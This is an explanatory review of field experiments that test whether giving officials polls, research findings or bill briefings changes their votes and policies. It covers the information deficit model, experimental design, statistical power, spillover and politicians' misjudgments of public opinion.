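# Informing legislators and officials: what field experiments show about changes in their decisions

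## The information deficit model applied to officials

The information deficit model is the view that people decide badly because they lack facts, and that supplying the facts will change their decisions. The term entered social science in the 1980s, in arguments about the public and science (Nerlich 2017). The same view underlies much ordinary work around governments, such as think tanks' briefs for ministers, universities' research digests for city halls, and pollsters' reports to legislators on what their districts want. Researchers have tested whether supplying facts works with field experiments, which randomly assign a real intervention to people in their ordinary work and observe what they then do. Here the people are officials, both elected politicians and appointed civil servants, and the intervention is a poll, a research finding or a briefing. The researchers look at how the officials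 then vote, which bills they sign and which policies they adopt.

### The model and its record with the public

The US National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) treats the information deficit model as simple, appealing and false. It rejects the claim that a lack of information "fully explains" why people do not accept scientific claims or support policies that fit the evidence. That still allows for facts sometimes changing minds, which hardly anyone doubts. *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) points out that the model also assumes everyone who receives the facts will interpret them in the same way and reason from them objectively to the experts' conclusion.

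The deficit model has fared badly with the public. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found only a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and thinking well of science. The National Academies point out that people weigh values and interests alongside facts. People also get most of their science second-hand, from sources they trust to different degrees. Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, object that critics read too much into the weak correlation, which concerns textbook knowledge. They see substantial evidence that information about risks and benefits, social norms or what a person can do about a problem shifts beliefs, even when communication is one-way. A briefing on the costs of a bill is much closer to that kind of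 information than to a textbook, so the findings on the public don't settle whether the model works for officials.

### Why officials might be different

Health researchers in particular have applied the model to government. According to Cairney and Oliver, in *Evidence-based policymaking is not like evidence-based medicine*, they commonly blame the gap between evidence and policy on poor dissemination, and too many of them expect policymakers who see the evidence to find it as persuasive as scientists do. Oliver, Lorenc and Innvær (2014), in *New directions in evidence-based policy research*, reviewed 145 studies and found surprisingly little information about how much evidence policymakers use. Most of the studies relied on people's impressions, gathered in interviews or surveys. Researchers had then taken the absence of data as confirmation that policymakers ignore evidence.

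There are still reasons to expect more of officials than of the public. Making decisions is their job, so a mayor who misunderstands property tax will run a tax office on that mistake, while a citizen loses almost nothing by making it. Officials also have staff to read for them, and a single official's choice can bind thousands of people who never see the evidence, so informing one person may be enough. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied Brazilian mayors, who are directly elected and individually hold wide legal power over the matters their municipalities control. Officials also answer to voters and parties, which gives them a motive to find out what voters want and which policies will work.

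Most of these are also reasons to doubt that information will change officials' decisions. Good staff may have already supplied the missing information before any researcher arrives. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes research in which legislators have too much information and do not know which of it to trust. An individual legislator also has little incentive to become an expert because there is no credible way to share the expertise with colleagues. Unlike a mayor, who can act alone, a legislator casts one vote among many. An official who answers to a party has a reason to disregard a finding the party dislikes.

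Legislators sometimes don't know what they are voting for. Zelizer recounts how in 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, known as the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control". The sponsor had introduced the resolution as a prank on his colleagues. That vote had no consequences, but in 2018 West Virginia's legislators, trying to give teachers a smaller raise, passed the wrong version of the bill and gave them the full raise.

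### The argument in four steps

For officials, the deficit argument needs four premises:

1. **Gap.** The official lacks a fact, or believes something false, that bears on a decision.
2. **Reception.** When someone offers the information, the official takes it in: turns up, opens the email, reads the page and understands it.
3. **Belief revision.** Having taken it in, the official changes the relevant belief in the direction the information supports.
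4. **Decision.** Holding the new belief, the official acts differently.

The conclusion, that informing officials changes what they decide, follows only where all four hold for the same official on the same question.

Take an invented mayor of a town of 20,000 people, many of whom pay their property tax late or never. Research from elsewhere has found that a plain reminder letter gets more people to pay, and someone sends the mayor a two-page brief about it. (Hjort and colleagues ran a real experiment in Brazil on this very policy. The mayor's figures below are made up.)

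The town may already send such letters, in which case there is no gap to close and the brief changes nothing. About a third of the municipalities in the Brazilian comparison group were already using reminders.

A town may also send no letters because the brief arrived in the week of a flood and an aide filed it, leaving the mayor no better informed. In Brazil, researchers invited mayors to a 45-minute session during a convention, and 37.9% of them came.

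Suppose she does read it. She may decide that studies from other countries tell her nothing about a town where people skip the tax because they have no money. More likely she moves part of the way. Hjort and colleagues found that officials who learned a study's result ended up, on average, at a weighted average of their earlier estimate and the study's finding:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × finding

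where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the official gives the study. Say the mayor thought a letter would bring in 1 extra household in every 100, and the research says 9. If w is 0 she stays at 1. If w is a quarter she arrives at 3.

That may still not be enough to change a decision. If printing and postage pay for themselves only when at least 4 extra households in 100 respond, a mayor who has raised her estimate from 1 to 3 will sensibly still send no letters. If w were a half, her estimate would reach 5 and the letters would be worth sending. *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, by Nellis, Dunning and colleagues, summarises an economic model by Vivalt and Coville that generalises this point. In the model, the benefit of one more study is the probability that it changes the choice between two programmes, multiplied by the expected gain from switching. Simulations and data on what policymakers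 already believed suggested that a study seldom changes the choice.

Politics also affects what officials do with evidence. A mayor who is convinced by a study may still do nothing because an election is near and she has promised to go easy on taxpayers, or because the council controls the postage budget. She might also quote the study in a speech to defend a collection drive she had already planned. *Evidence-informed policymaking in practice*, on child-health policy, calls this symbolic use and distinguishes it from instrumental use, where evidence directly changes what happens, and conceptual use, where it improves people's general understanding.

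A brief that does tolerably well at every step can still change few policies, because the losses compound. Suppose 100 mayors are sent a brief recommending that their towns send letters, and 70 of them lack the information in it. If 40% of those 70 take in the brief, 28 are left. If half of the 28 revise their beliefs enough to matter, and half of those are free to act, 7 towns start sending letters. Anyone who hoped for 50 will call that a failure. The total also doesn't show where the mayors dropped out, which a sender needs to know to do better. A shorter brief might help more mayors take it in, but it wouldn't change the council's control over the budget.

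### Three kinds of information

Officials in these experiments received quite different kinds of information. Some received constituent opinion, usually a poll of their own district. Others received research on a policy's effects, such as the tax-letter studies. Others received technical facts about a pending bill: what it would change in existing law, who would qualify and what it would cost.

A single document can combine different kinds of information. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, describe a one-page report that a college's lobbyist sent to legislators in a northeastern US state about a programme of building grants. The report included when the state had set up the programme, the relevant section of the code, and the fact that only half of the previous year's applications had received money. It also included a claim about effects, that the grants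 had helped create 10,000 jobs.

The three kinds of information require different things of the official. A poll can change a vote only if the legislator wants to follow the district, and Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, concluded from a field experiment that most state legislators do not care about learning public opinion. If so, the argument would fail at the point where legislators receive the information, however wrong they are about their voters. Research on a policy's effects is useful only if the official shares the policy's goal. The tax-letter studies, for example, are useful to a mayor who wants more people to pay their taxes.

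Predicting how officials will respond to technical facts requires fewer assumptions about their goals than predicting how they will respond to a poll, but the prediction is less definite. A legislator who learns what a bill costs might come to support it or oppose it. In Zelizer's experiments, information raised support on average, which he attributes to reduced uncertainty, and the increase was largest for bills that legislators were already ideologically inclined to support. With a poll, the predicted direction depends on the district, so the researcher has to test whether votes moved towards local opinion. Counting votes in favour would miss the effect if half the districts wanted the bill and half did not.

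### Informing, advising and applying pressure

In the deficit model, informing an official means supplying facts without changing the consequences of each choice. Pressure changes those consequences, for instance through a campaign donation or a threat to fund an opponent. Advice recommends a choice, with or without evidence. Lobbying is a broader term for attempts to influence officials on behalf of some interest, and a lobbyist may inform, advise and apply pressure in a single meeting. Camp and colleagues therefore separate lobbyists' campaign resources from their expertise, and tested the effect of expertise.

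Polls are hard to classify. Delivering a poll to a legislator counts as informing, because the poll reveals voters' opinions without changing them. But the legislator could reasonably take its arrival as a sign that somebody is watching the vote and may publicise it, in which case some of the effect comes from receiving the poll rather than from its results.

The effect of information is harder to separate from the effect of advice. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have influenced the Brazilian mayors just as much. The session may also have simply drawn the mayors' attention to tax collection, but Hjort and colleagues note as evidence against this that it had no effect on the use of another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying. In two of their experiments, Camp and colleagues addressed a similar problem by having the lobbyist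 ask every legislator to support a programme publicly, but send the research page only to randomly chosen ones. Both groups got the request, so it could not explain any effect of the page.

Facts are also of limited use to an official who sees a different problem. Cairney and Oliver distinguish uncertainty, a shortage of information, from ambiguity, where people have yet to settle how to understand the problem. More evidence reduces uncertainty, but they argue that ambiguity is reduced by framing and persuasion. They leave scientists to choose how far to go, from the pure scientist who supplies findings, through the "honest broker" who helps to define the problem, to open persuasion. If the hypothetical mayor regards unpaid tax as a question of fairness to poor households, a study of response rates does not address her concern.

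A decision against the evidence is not necessarily a mistake. The National Academies observe that people may understand the science, take it into account and still act otherwise. Whether the communicator has then failed depends on whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. Oliver and colleagues add that researchers have hardly tested the assumption that more use of evidence produces better policy. The experiments can establish that information changed a decision, but few of them could establish whether the change was for the better.

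### Why watching informed officials is not enough

Experiments cost much more than comparing officials who had the information with officials who did not, but they are needed because, in Zelizer's words, "Information is not randomly provided." Party leaders and committees choose when to share what they know, and legislators give each other cues for strategic reasons. A member who asks staff for a briefing on a veterans' bill has quite possibly already decided to back it. Nellis and colleagues mention that officials sometimes seek out evidence to legitimate a choice after making it. In both cases the decision leads the official to seek the information, so a simple comparison would get cause and effect backwards.

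Younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to attend the Brazilian session. Suppose half of the mayors who attended went on to send reminder letters, compared with 30% of those who did not attend. If young graduates adopt new administrative tools more readily anyway, the whole difference of 20 percentage points could have appeared without the session. An analyst can adjust for age and education, which are in the records. It is much harder to adjust for how much a mayor already cared about collecting taxes, which probably drew some of them to a talk on the subject. When a lottery decides whom to invite, the share of keen mayors is roughly the same among the invited and the uninvited. Prior keenness can then explain a difference between the two groups only through a chance imbalance, whose likely size a statistician can calculate.

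## How an experiment can show that a decision changed

Researchers can randomly select officials, bills, or pairs of an official and a bill. Zelizer used pairs while interning for a bipartisan veterans' caucus in a US state legislature. For each of 76 legislators, he randomly selected four of 16 veterans' bills and set out to brief the legislator on them in person. In another experiment, first-term legislators each proposed two or more bills, and he randomly selected which one each would present to colleagues.

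These lotteries tend to leave out the most powerful members. Zelizer excluded party leaders from the briefings because they knew what the study was for, and Camp and colleagues excluded leaders who were too important to their lobbyist to be assigned at random. The results may therefore not hold for the people with the most say over which bills get a vote.

After recording the votes or signatures, the researcher has to judge whether chance in the random assignment could have produced the difference between the groups. One method assumes that the briefing affected nobody, so every legislator would have acted the same way in either group. A computer then repeats the random assignment thousands of times (Zelizer ran 10,000 repetitions), keeps the recorded behaviour fixed, and counts how often a difference at least as large as the real one appears. By convention, researchers call a result statistically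 significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

### From clicks to adopted policy

What an experiment can show depends on what the researcher measures afterwards. The outcomes below are listed in order of how close they are to a decision, starting with the furthest.

| Outcome | What a difference between the groups establishes | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
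| Clicks | Someone in the office opened the message | Whether the official read it or believed it |
| Stated beliefs | Answers moved towards the evidence | Whether the answers are sincere, and whether they last |
| Stated intentions | Officials told the researcher they would act | Whether they will |
| Public statements | Officials were willing to take a side in public | Whether their votes will follow |
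| Cosponsorship | Officials put their names to a particular bill | Whether the bill will get a vote |
| Recorded votes | Officials used their formal power differently | Whether the result changed |
| Adopted policy | The government changed its rules or programmes | Whether practice followed, and whether anyone benefited |

Officials in an experiment who receive no email have nothing to click on, so researchers can compare clicks only between officials who receive different versions of a message.

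Stated beliefs and intentions are open to demand effects, where people respond as they think the researcher would like. If a researcher hands a mayor a study of tax reminders and then asks what she thinks of them, she can guess the hoped-for answer and give it without consequence. Public records are less prone to this problem. Zelizer told legislators that the briefings were a new effort to spread information and that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills, but not that he would later look up which bills they had signed. Some may still have signed to please the person who briefed them, but their signatures were real decisions. Surveys of legislators have a further problem, because Zelizer found them more willing to accept information than to admit what they did not know.

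Votes and cosponsorships are better outcomes to measure than tweets, but they don't always exist. Camp and colleagues counted tweets in three of their lobbying experiments because two of these concerned single items in a state budget, which legislators don't cosponsor or vote on separately.

A roll-call vote is closer to the decision than cosponsorship is, but it may reveal less about what a legislator thinks. Zelizer quotes the former US senator Richard Lugar, who said that votes often depend on parliamentary circumstances, while members consider very carefully what they sponsor. Members also sign far fewer bills than they vote for. Even so, signatures can be easy to get. After one bill's sponsor asked for names during the floor debate, 78% of the legislators whom Zelizer had not briefed on the bill cosponsored it.

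Votes are also scarce. Only 6 of Zelizer's 16 bills reached the floor, and only one of those drew any votes against. If briefings had helped some bills reach the floor, comparing floor votes would have been misleading, because the briefings would have affected which bills were voted on.

A changed vote does not always change whether a bill passes. Suppose a bill needs 50 votes in a chamber of 99. Winning over 5 opponents makes the difference only if the bill already had between 45 and 49 votes. The one contested bill in Zelizer's experiment had an error in its first draft, and the briefings on it were critical. The briefed legislators were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it than the others, 93% of whom voted yes. But he had assigned only about 19 members to a briefing on that bill, so it lost roughly 3 votes and still passed in its corrected form.

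To find out whether information changes which bills pass, a researcher has to choose at random which bills legislators get information about, and there are never many bills to choose from. Zelizer's experiment with first-term legislators ended up with 25. Bills chosen for discussion were 5 percentage points less likely to pass, but with so few bills, the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 40-point fall to a 30-point rise.

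Legislators may reverse their decision after passing a bill, so a researcher who records only the first vote may count a success that does not last. One of the bills that the first-term legislators discussed, outside the experiment, required booster seats for children up to the age of twelve. It passed the state house with two-thirds in favour. After conservative activists protested, legislators recalled the bill from the governor's desk, and two-thirds of the house now opposed it.

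Mayors and agency heads can often adopt a policy without assembling a majority, so adoption is a more practical outcome to study among them than among legislators. Researchers still need to check that the policy was carried out, because a town can announce reminder letters and never send any.

### Counting the officials who never read it

Suppose researchers email a report to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials. Only 10% of those officials open it, and reading it raises their support for a bill by 20 percentage points. The other 90% behave as they would have anyway. Across everyone who was sent the report, support rises by

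0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 0 = 2 points.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcomes between everyone offered the information and everyone not offered it, whether or not they took it in. It measures the effect of sending out the report, which is what the sender wants to know. It can be tiny even when the report is very persuasive to the people who read it.

Comparing the officials who opened the report with everybody else would not isolate its effect, because the openers chose to read it, just as some mayors chose to attend the Brazilian session. Researchers usually divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in uptake between the two groups. Here that gives 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 points, the effect on those reached. The division is valid only if receiving the email had no effect on the people who left it unopened. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average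 Treatment Effect* calls this assumption the exclusion restriction. (EGAP, or Evidence in Governance and Politics, is a network of researchers and practitioners who run field experiments.) An informative subject line would break the assumption. If the words "Your district supports this bill" raised support among the non-openers by just 1 point, the intention-to-treat effect would be 2.9 points, and dividing by 0.10 would give an estimate of 29 points instead of 20.

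The comparison group may also receive the information. In Zelizer's experiment with first-term legislators, sponsors presented 7 of the 9 bills selected in the draw and 1 of the 16 that were not. The share of bills presented therefore differed by about 71 percentage points, so the effect of discussing a bill was about 1.4 times the intention-to-treat effect.

Alternatively, researchers can send the comparison group an unrelated message. In a voting experiment that EGAP describes, some people received automated calls urging them to vote and others received calls urging them to recycle. The researchers could then compare the people who answered the phone in each group. Researchers could do the same with legislators by emailing the comparison group a poll on an unrelated issue, as long as recipients can't tell the two groups' emails apart before opening them.

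With either method, the answer applies only to officials who open such a message when they get one. The other 90% might have found the report either less convincing or more so.

### How large an effect a legislature can reveal

Imagine a chamber of 100 legislators, half of whom support a bill. Researchers brief 50 of them and leave the other 50 alone. Even if the briefing does nothing, the two groups will rarely split in exactly the same way. The standard error measures how far the difference between them typically strays from the true effect through luck in the draw:

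√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 19.6 points here. A true effect of exactly that size would reach the threshold only about half the time, since luck pushes the measured difference down as often as up. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power* gives 80% as the target in many disciplines. Reaching it takes another 0.84 standard errors:

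(1.96 + 0.84) × 10 = 28 points.

In an experiment where 50 legislators receive a briefing, it would have to change the votes of 14 of them before the researchers could expect to detect its effect. Changing 5 votes would be enough to decide a close bill, but an experiment of this size would detect that 10-point effect only about 17% of the time.

Dilution greatly increases the sample needed. Detecting the 2-point effect of the emailed report with 80% power would take 19,600 officials, or 196 chambers of 100. Dividing the estimated effect by the uptake rate does not help, because it increases the standard error too. In the chamber of 100, an estimate of 2 points with a standard error of 10 becomes an estimate of 20 points with a standard error of about 100.

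Researchers can reduce the noise by adjusting for variables that predict the outcome. In a simulated example from EGAP, age and gender explain about two-thirds of the variation in people's incomes, and an analysis that adjusts for them needs only 500 people to match the precision of an unadjusted analysis with 1,500. If party and past votes predicted a roll call equally well, the smallest reliably detectable effect in the chamber of 100 would fall from 28 points to about 16. But when a vote is that predictable, fewer legislators are probably open to persuasion.

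Another remedy is to use several bills. If researchers follow the same 100 legislators on 16 bills each, and brief each legislator on 4 of the 16, they have 1,600 observations, 400 with a briefing and 1,200 without. If these are independent and support is still one half, the standard error drops to 2.9 points and the detectable effect to about 8. Zelizer's 76 legislators and 16 bills gave 1,216 observations. His standard error was 2.2 points, or 1.7 after he adjusted for differences in how popular the bills were and how often the legislators signed.

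The observations are not fully independent, though. Sixteen decisions by one legislator contain less information than single decisions by sixteen legislators, because a member who signs nearly everything will look much the same on every bill. How much this matters depends on the lottery. Suppose researchers brief half the legislators on all 16 bills and the other half on none. If the correlation between one legislator's decisions is 0.2, the 1,600 observations are worth only

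1,600 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 400 independent ones.

When bills are randomly chosen for briefings separately for each legislator, a legislator who habitually signs bills appears in both the briefed and unbriefed groups, so her habit largely cancels out. Zelizer relied on this when he treated each pairing of legislator and bill as a separate unit. In the following year's experiment, which Camp and colleagues also report, legislators were first randomly assigned to meet the staffer, an outside advocate, or neither. Camp and colleagues therefore calculated standard errors that allow for correlation among each legislator's decisions. Even when bills are drawn separately for each legislator, a briefing on one veterans' bill might change how a legislator sees the next one. Zelizer had to assume that it did not, and found little sign that it did.

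### When information reaches the comparison group

Legislators talk to each other, so a briefing given to one may influence another who was meant to receive none. This is called spillover, and most analyses of experiments assume it doesn't happen.

Suppose support for a bill is 50% without any briefings, and a briefing raises it to 70%. If the briefed legislators pass on what they learned and support in the comparison group rises to 60%, the experiment will measure an effect of 10 points instead of 20. Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If the new supporters provoke their rivals in the comparison group, and support there drops to 45%, the measured effect will be 25 points. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers* cautions that the direction of the bias is generally very hard to guess, so a researcher can't assume that the true effect is at least as large as the measured one.

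Zelizer measured spillover between legislators who shared offices. Most legislators in the state worked in suites with one or two colleagues, often friends. In the second year of briefings, he arranged the lottery so that no two officemates were briefed on the same bill, so many legislators were exposed to a briefing only through a colleague. Across both years, a legislator's own briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points, and an officemate's briefing raised it by 3.5. He reports that allowing for this spillover did not change the results of his first experiment.

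An analysis like this requires researchers to guess who influences whom. Zelizer also tried linking legislators who sat at neighbouring desks, represented neighbouring districts or had similar ideologies, but the standard errors were more than twice as large, too large to tell which kind of tie mattered most. Phadke and Desmarais (2019) applied several models of who influences whom to two published experiments on state legislatures in *Considering Network Effects in the Design and Analysis of Field Experiments*, and found mixed evidence of spillover. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by choosing officials who are unlikely to be in touch, which is easier with the mayors of distant towns than with members of one chamber.

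### Missing studies and null results

Small experiments and selective publication together make information look more effective than it is. If 100 research teams each tested a briefing with a true effect of 10 points in a chamber of 100 legislators, about 17 would get a statistically significant result. Practically all of those 17 would report an effect of 19.6 points or more, because smaller estimates would not be significant. If journals published only those results, a careful reader would conclude that briefings are at least twice as effective as they are. A large estimate from a small study is therefore weak evidence that the true effect is large.

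Selection can also happen within a study. If a briefing had no effect and a team measured all seven outcomes in the table, the team would have a 30% chance of finding at least one significant result, assuming the outcomes were unrelated. Researchers guard against this by registering their main outcome and analysis in advance, or by requiring stronger evidence when they run several tests. Zelizer concedes that his result on the contested bill is open to this criticism because he singled out the bill afterwards.

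Publishing null results, those that are not statistically significant, corrects part of the bias. Camp and colleagues published four together and argued that any assessment of lobbyists' influence has to include them. But Slough points out in *Statistical Power* that a null result is hard to learn from when the study had little power. If the chamber of 100 produced an estimate of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about −15 to +25. The briefing might have done nothing or persuaded a fifth of the legislators who received it.

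The width of that interval is more informative than the word "insignificant". *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2017) corrected an earlier reanalysis of an experiment with New Mexico legislators and reported an interval for spillover from −32.5 to +20 points, which rules out very little. Camp and colleagues estimated that being assigned to the outside advocate who lobbied on veterans' bills changed cosponsorship by −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. That gives an interval from about −5 to +3, so a 10-point rise is very unlikely, though a 2-point rise remains possible.

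## What officials get wrong before anyone informs them

The deficit argument assumes that officials lack information, but their decisions alone don't show whether they do. Imagine three state legislators who vote against background checks for gun buyers, in districts where most people want the checks. The first mistakenly believes that her district opposes them. The second knows what her district wants but thinks the checks infringe a right she promised to defend. The third has avoided polls because she plans to vote no and would rather not learn that she is defying her voters.

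A poll would help only a legislator who is mistaken about what her district wants. A legislator who disagrees with her district already knows what it wants, and one who avoids polls is uninformed by choice and can choose not to read the next poll too.

### Misjudging the voters

American politicians tend to think their voters are more conservative than they are. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 surveys from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked what percentage of people in the district would agree with various policies, and compared the answers with large public surveys. On average, the politicians overestimated support for the conservative position on every issue. In 2014 the error ranged from about 4 percentage points on letting employers refuse to cover birth control to 36 points on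 background checks for gun sales. About 84% of people in the average district supported the checks, but the politicians put the figure at 48%.

Republicans made larger errors than Democrats. They underestimated support for same-sex marriage by about 15 points, while Democrats underestimated it by 2. But even Democrats underestimated support for background checks by 32 points, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole explanation. The politicians' estimates of support for a policy rose steadily with actual support. They therefore had a fair idea of how their district compared with others, but they placed nearly all districts too far to the right.

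Broockman and Skovron suspect that US politicians overestimate the public's conservatism because they hear from an unrepresentative set of people. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to have contacted their member of the US House. For *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (2023), Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that most of them also overestimated the public's conservatism. Yet on most issues, conservatives in those countries were no more likely than liberals to contact politicians, so unequal contact may not explain the error there.

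Politicians also mistake their own opinions for their voters'. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, matched surveys of Swedish members of parliament between 1985 and 2006 with surveys of voters. The MPs were asked whether most of their own party's voters supported various policies, and they were right 73% of the time. In Pereira's model, an MP who agreed with the majority of those voters had a 90% chance of being right about them, and one who disagreed had a 52% chance. An MP who assumed that voters shared her opinions would always have been right when they agreed and always wrong when they disagreed, so the Swedish MPs had some real information. They were also 12 percentage points less likely to identify the majority correctly when their party's white-collar voters disagreed with it, though the drop was smaller among MPs who often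 met blue-collar unions.

*Inaccurate Politicians*, by Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, uses the interviews from the same four countries and compares the politicians' errors with those of ordinary citizens given the same task. The 488 politicians who estimated general public opinion (the Swiss did not) were off by 17.6 percentage points on average. Citizens were off by 20.9, and random guesses would have been off by 29 to 32, depending on the country. If the wish for re-election makes politicians study public opinion, they still judge it only slightly better than citizens do. The politicians put the majority on the wrong side for 29% of policies, and in 70% of those cases at least 60% of the public was on one side.

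### Disputes over measurement

The surveys of the public could be wrong. Broockman and Skovron checked this using the few districts where both parties' candidates had responded. On same-sex marriage, the Republicans in those districts underestimated support by about 10 points, while the Democrats' average estimate was not significantly different from the survey figure. Two candidates who give different estimates for the same district cannot both be right, so at least some of the error must be the politicians'. The evidence is weaker on background checks, where the Democrats' average estimate was 28 points below the survey figure and the Republicans' was 39 points below. The parties' disagreement accounts for only 11 of those points, and some of the rest could in principle come from the survey overstating public support.

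Another objection is that politicians may be thinking of people who vote, or of their own party's voters, rather than everyone in the district. Broockman and Skovron repeated their 2014 comparison using only people who had voted that year, and the errors were similar. Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians were about as inaccurate on their own party's voters as on the general public. Politicians may also be predicting how people would vote after a long campaign, which can differ from what those people tell a pollster. To avoid this, Walgrave and colleagues explicitly asked politicians how a representative sample would answer.

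A legislator deciding how to vote may care only which side has the majority, so Walgrave and colleagues counted wrong majorities as well as percentage errors. But that count can also mislead. They treated an answer of exactly 50% as correct, so a politician who always answered 50% would have had a perfect score. And if the true figure was 52%, an answer of 48% would have counted as the same mistake as an answer of 10%.

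Politicians may also find it unnatural to sum up a varied constituency in a single number. In 2024, nearly 800 Canadian municipal politicians placed twenty tokens, each standing for 5% of local residents, along a left-right scale. Averaging the tokens gave a much more accurate estimate of residents' ideology than the politicians' single-number answers and halved the overestimate of conservatism. Some of the error in other surveys may therefore come from how the question is asked. But the task measured general ideology, so it does not show how much of the 36-point error on background checks this method would remove.

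Researchers also disagree about whether the errors generally lean to the right. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, some said they found that American elites strongly tend to believe the public agrees with them, but found less support for an overall conservative bias. If most politicians overestimate how conservative the public is, sending them accurate polls should move them to the left on average. If they mainly project their own opinions, the polls should push liberal and conservative politicians in opposite directions.

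### Facts about the country and the district

Officials answer questions about politically contested facts more accurately than the public does. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) asked 743 US state and local officials, three-quarters of them elected, and samples of the public eight questions on matters such as the amount of voter fraud, the unemployment rate and the safety of genetically modified food. Officials were more accurate on all eight, by 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. After adjustment for education, age, sex and race, the difference was statistically significant on five.

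This greater accuracy did not narrow the gap between the parties. For example, if Democrats among the public scored 0.7 on a question and Republicans scored 0.5, officials who scored 0.8 and 0.6 would know more than the public but be just as divided. Lee and colleagues found roughly this pattern, except on voter fraud, where officials were more divided than the public. Republicans tended to be more accurate about the share of income tax that the richest 1% pay, and Democrats about climate change. A general lack of facts would not obviously explain why each party's errors suit its own positions. Lee and colleagues suggest that officials want to be right about policy but also want to hold beliefs that support their party's positions.

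Appointed officials can be badly wrong about the places they administer. In *Hierarchy and Information*, Rogger and Somani (2023) tested Ethiopian civil servants on statistics such as a district's population and school enrolment, and report that 49% made errors of at least half the benchmark figure. If the records showed 10,000 pupils, an error that large would mean an answer of 5,000 or fewer, or 15,000 or more. According to the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2019), which funded the research, the officials relied mainly on their own impressions of citizens when making operational decisions.

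Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. Agness, Dupas and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Know, Don't Care?* that the benchmark statistics were between two and nine years old, so an official who knew the current enrolment could count as wrong. But they still found large errors when they compared the answers of 626 local officials in and around Addis Ababa with a recent survey of residents. Only 7% of the officials estimated the frequency of power cuts to within 10% of what households reported. When asked which five of 14 policy areas mattered most to the public, the officials got 2.5 right on average, compared with 1.8 expected from picking at random.

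Rogger and Somani also tested whether giving officials the statistics would reduce their errors. They arranged for randomly selected organisations to receive a briefing containing the figures they would later ask about. According to the World Bank, it went out as a government circular, the civil service's usual channel. The errors of officials in these organisations were 0.28 standard deviations smaller than those of other officials. If errors follow a bell curve, a typical official in the briefed group was more accurate than about 61% of the comparison group.

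This is good evidence that some of the officials simply didn't know the figures, since their errors shrank once they received them. But all the improvement came from organisations with below-average management. Perhaps staff in better-run organisations already had reasons to find out what they needed to know, so a briefing would add less. Rogger and Somani measured the improvement only two weeks after the officials received the figures, so the officials may not have remembered them for long.

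### Predicting what a policy will achieve

An official choosing between policies also needs to know what each would do. Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025), in *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, studied programmes that encourage people to walk by donating to charity for the steps they take. They first ran a field experiment with 808 people in Japan. For one week, some participants earned 10 yen for every 1,000 steps, while others earned the same amount for a disaster-relief fund. The personal payments raised walking by about 1,000 steps a day, but the donations had no statistically significant effect.

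Sasaki and colleagues then told 1,200 local government officials that people who received the payments had walked 6,740 steps a day, and asked them to predict the figure for donations. The average prediction was 6,876, but the actual figure was 5,905. About 40% of the officials expected donations to work better than payments. The officials also predicted that 55% of walkers would choose donations if they could have either, but only 19% did.

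Some very high guesses raised the average prediction, so it overstates the typical official's error. The median prediction was 6,300 steps. The officials were also forecasting the result of a new experiment, which is harder than knowing the existing research. Sasaki and colleagues mention earlier evidence that leading behavioural economists often mispredict experimental results too. Still, an official who expects donations to increase walking more than payments do could choose the wrong programme for that purpose, and evidence could correct that error.

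### Ignorance, disagreement and avoidance

Factual questions help to separate ignorance from disagreement, because someone can oppose background checks and still report accurately how many constituents want them. But some people may use a factual question to express loyalty to their party. Lee and colleagues cite research in which paying members of the public for correct answers narrowed the partisan gap in their answers. Lee and colleagues could not test whether the officials they surveyed answered sincerely. Neither could Broockman and Skovron, but many of the politicians they surveyed said that their own party's position was unpopular in the district when a majority supported it. Politicians trying to justify their positions are unlikely to have made that mistake on purpose.

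Sasaki and colleagues went further by paying officials for accurate predictions and measuring their goals separately. When choosing between hypothetical programmes, the officials valued improvements in participants' health more than increases in step counts. They also valued higher participation and a better public opinion of the organiser. A separate survey suggested that citizens like a local government more when its programme donates to charity than when it pays participants cash, though the evidence was weak. An official who knew that donations added no steps could therefore still reasonably choose them to improve the government's reputation. Sasaki and colleagues could not tell whether overestimating what donations achieve led officials to value these other outcomes, or the other way round.

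Avoidance of information is harder to detect. Most of the politicians Broockman and Skovron surveyed in 2014 had conducted no polls, but polls are expensive, so this does not show that they preferred not to know. Agness and colleagues measured more directly how much officials wanted information. They offered Ethiopian officials free report cards on residents' priorities, but required them to fill in a form to get one, and varied the form's length. Only 14% were willing to spend five minutes or more on the form, and 2% were willing to spend ten. Other officials were to receive a report card by default, and 5% of them were willing to spend at least five minutes filling in a form to refuse it.

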